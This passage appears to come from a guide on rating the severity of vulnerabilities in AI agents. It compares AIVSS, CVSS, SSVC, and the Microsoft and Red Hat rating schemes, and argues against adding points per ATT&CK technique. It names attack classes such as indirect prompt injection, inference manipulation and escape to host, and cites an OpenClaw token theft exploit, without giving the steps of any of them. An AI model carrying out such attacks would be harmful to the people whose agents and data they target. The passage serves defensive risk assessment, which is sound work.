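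A separate tool, *AIVSS Maturity and Prioritization*, keeps the CVSS severity bands but sorts findings instead of calculating a score. For each pair of a flaw and an agent risk, it records whether the risk is present, absent, unclear or not yet assessed. It drops the pairs where the risk is absent and sorts the rest by status, then by severity. A Low flaw with a confirmed agent risk therefore comes before a Critical flaw in an agent that nobody has assessed. Sorting avoids dubious arithmetic, but putting status before severity is also a judgement, and it favours the agents a team already knows best.

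Software vendors have their own categories for vulnerabilities. Microsoft (2023) added three for AI to its existing severity guide, so that outside researchers and its own engineers could discuss reports in the same terms. One is inference manipulation, in which an attacker changes a model's response to individual requests without changing the model. Microsoft uses the categories to guide how it sorts reports, and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. The categories haven't replaced CVSS, which Microsoft also used to score EchoLeak.

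Red Hat rates security issues in the AI models it supplies as Low, Moderate, Important or Critical. The rating depends on the flaw and its type, not the current threat, so it stays the same if someone publishes an exploit. AIVSS includes the current threat, so the minor flaw with a base score of 3.0 would score 5.5 with no reported exploit and 7.9 once attackers used it. A stable rating is easier to cite in an advisory, but a score that changes with the threat is more useful for deciding what to repair this week.

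### Can an ATT&CK mapping feed a severity score?

An ATT&CK mapping can supply evidence for a severity score, but a team shouldn't add points for each technique. A technique's identifier doesn't indicate severity, since Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) covers a command that prints the date as well as one that wipes a disk. Counting techniques doesn't work either, because a longer attack isn't necessarily a worse one, and in Anthropic's data the number of techniques was only weakly related to risk.

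Points for techniques would also repeat what the scores already contain:

| Technique | What CVSS 4.0 already counts | What AIVSS may count again |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698) | Little about the injection itself | Language, non-determinism |
| User Execution (T1204) | User interaction | Autonomy, if a person has to approve the action |
| Command and Scripting Interpreter (T1059) | Impact of the commands | Tools, self-modification |
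| Valid Accounts (T1078) | Privileges required, or impact if the attack provides the account | Identity |
| Escape to Host (T1611) | Impact on subsequent systems, if the host counts as one | Tools, if they run on the host |

The AIVSS formula does not use ATT&CK or ATLAS techniques. OWASP lists ATLAS as a reference for its categories.

ARiES is less clear about whether techniques earn points directly. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells carry the highest risk weight per person in their scoring. If those techniques do earn points directly, the scoring itself produces part of the link they found between the techniques and high scores. Extra points for stealth techniques would also count attempts to avoid detection twice, because those attempts already count under the threat component.

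Another proposal is to have experts estimate the probability that an attacker succeeds at each technique, then combine the estimates into an overall risk. In the discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one participant objects that asking the same experts about the final outcome would probably give a better estimate. The objection is strong for agents because steps that rely on the same model are hardly independent, as in ATAG's attack paths. Separate estimates still help a team decide which step to block.

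Teams could make a similar mistake with the threat multiplier in AIVSS. The multiplier depends on whether attackers are exploiting the particular flaw being scored, but ATLAS grades prompt injection as Realized because attackers have used it somewhere. A team that copied the ATLAS grade would give every injection flaw the highest multiplier, including flaws that nobody has attacked.

The evidence in a mapping is more useful for scoring than its technique labels. For the OpenClaw token theft, the mapping cites a published exploit that ran a command on the host. This supports High impact in CVSS and the proof-of-concept value for exploitation in both AIVSS and SSVC. If a victim's logs later showed the same steps, the techniques would stay the same, but the AIVSS multiplier would rise to 1 and the SSVC value would change to active exploitation.
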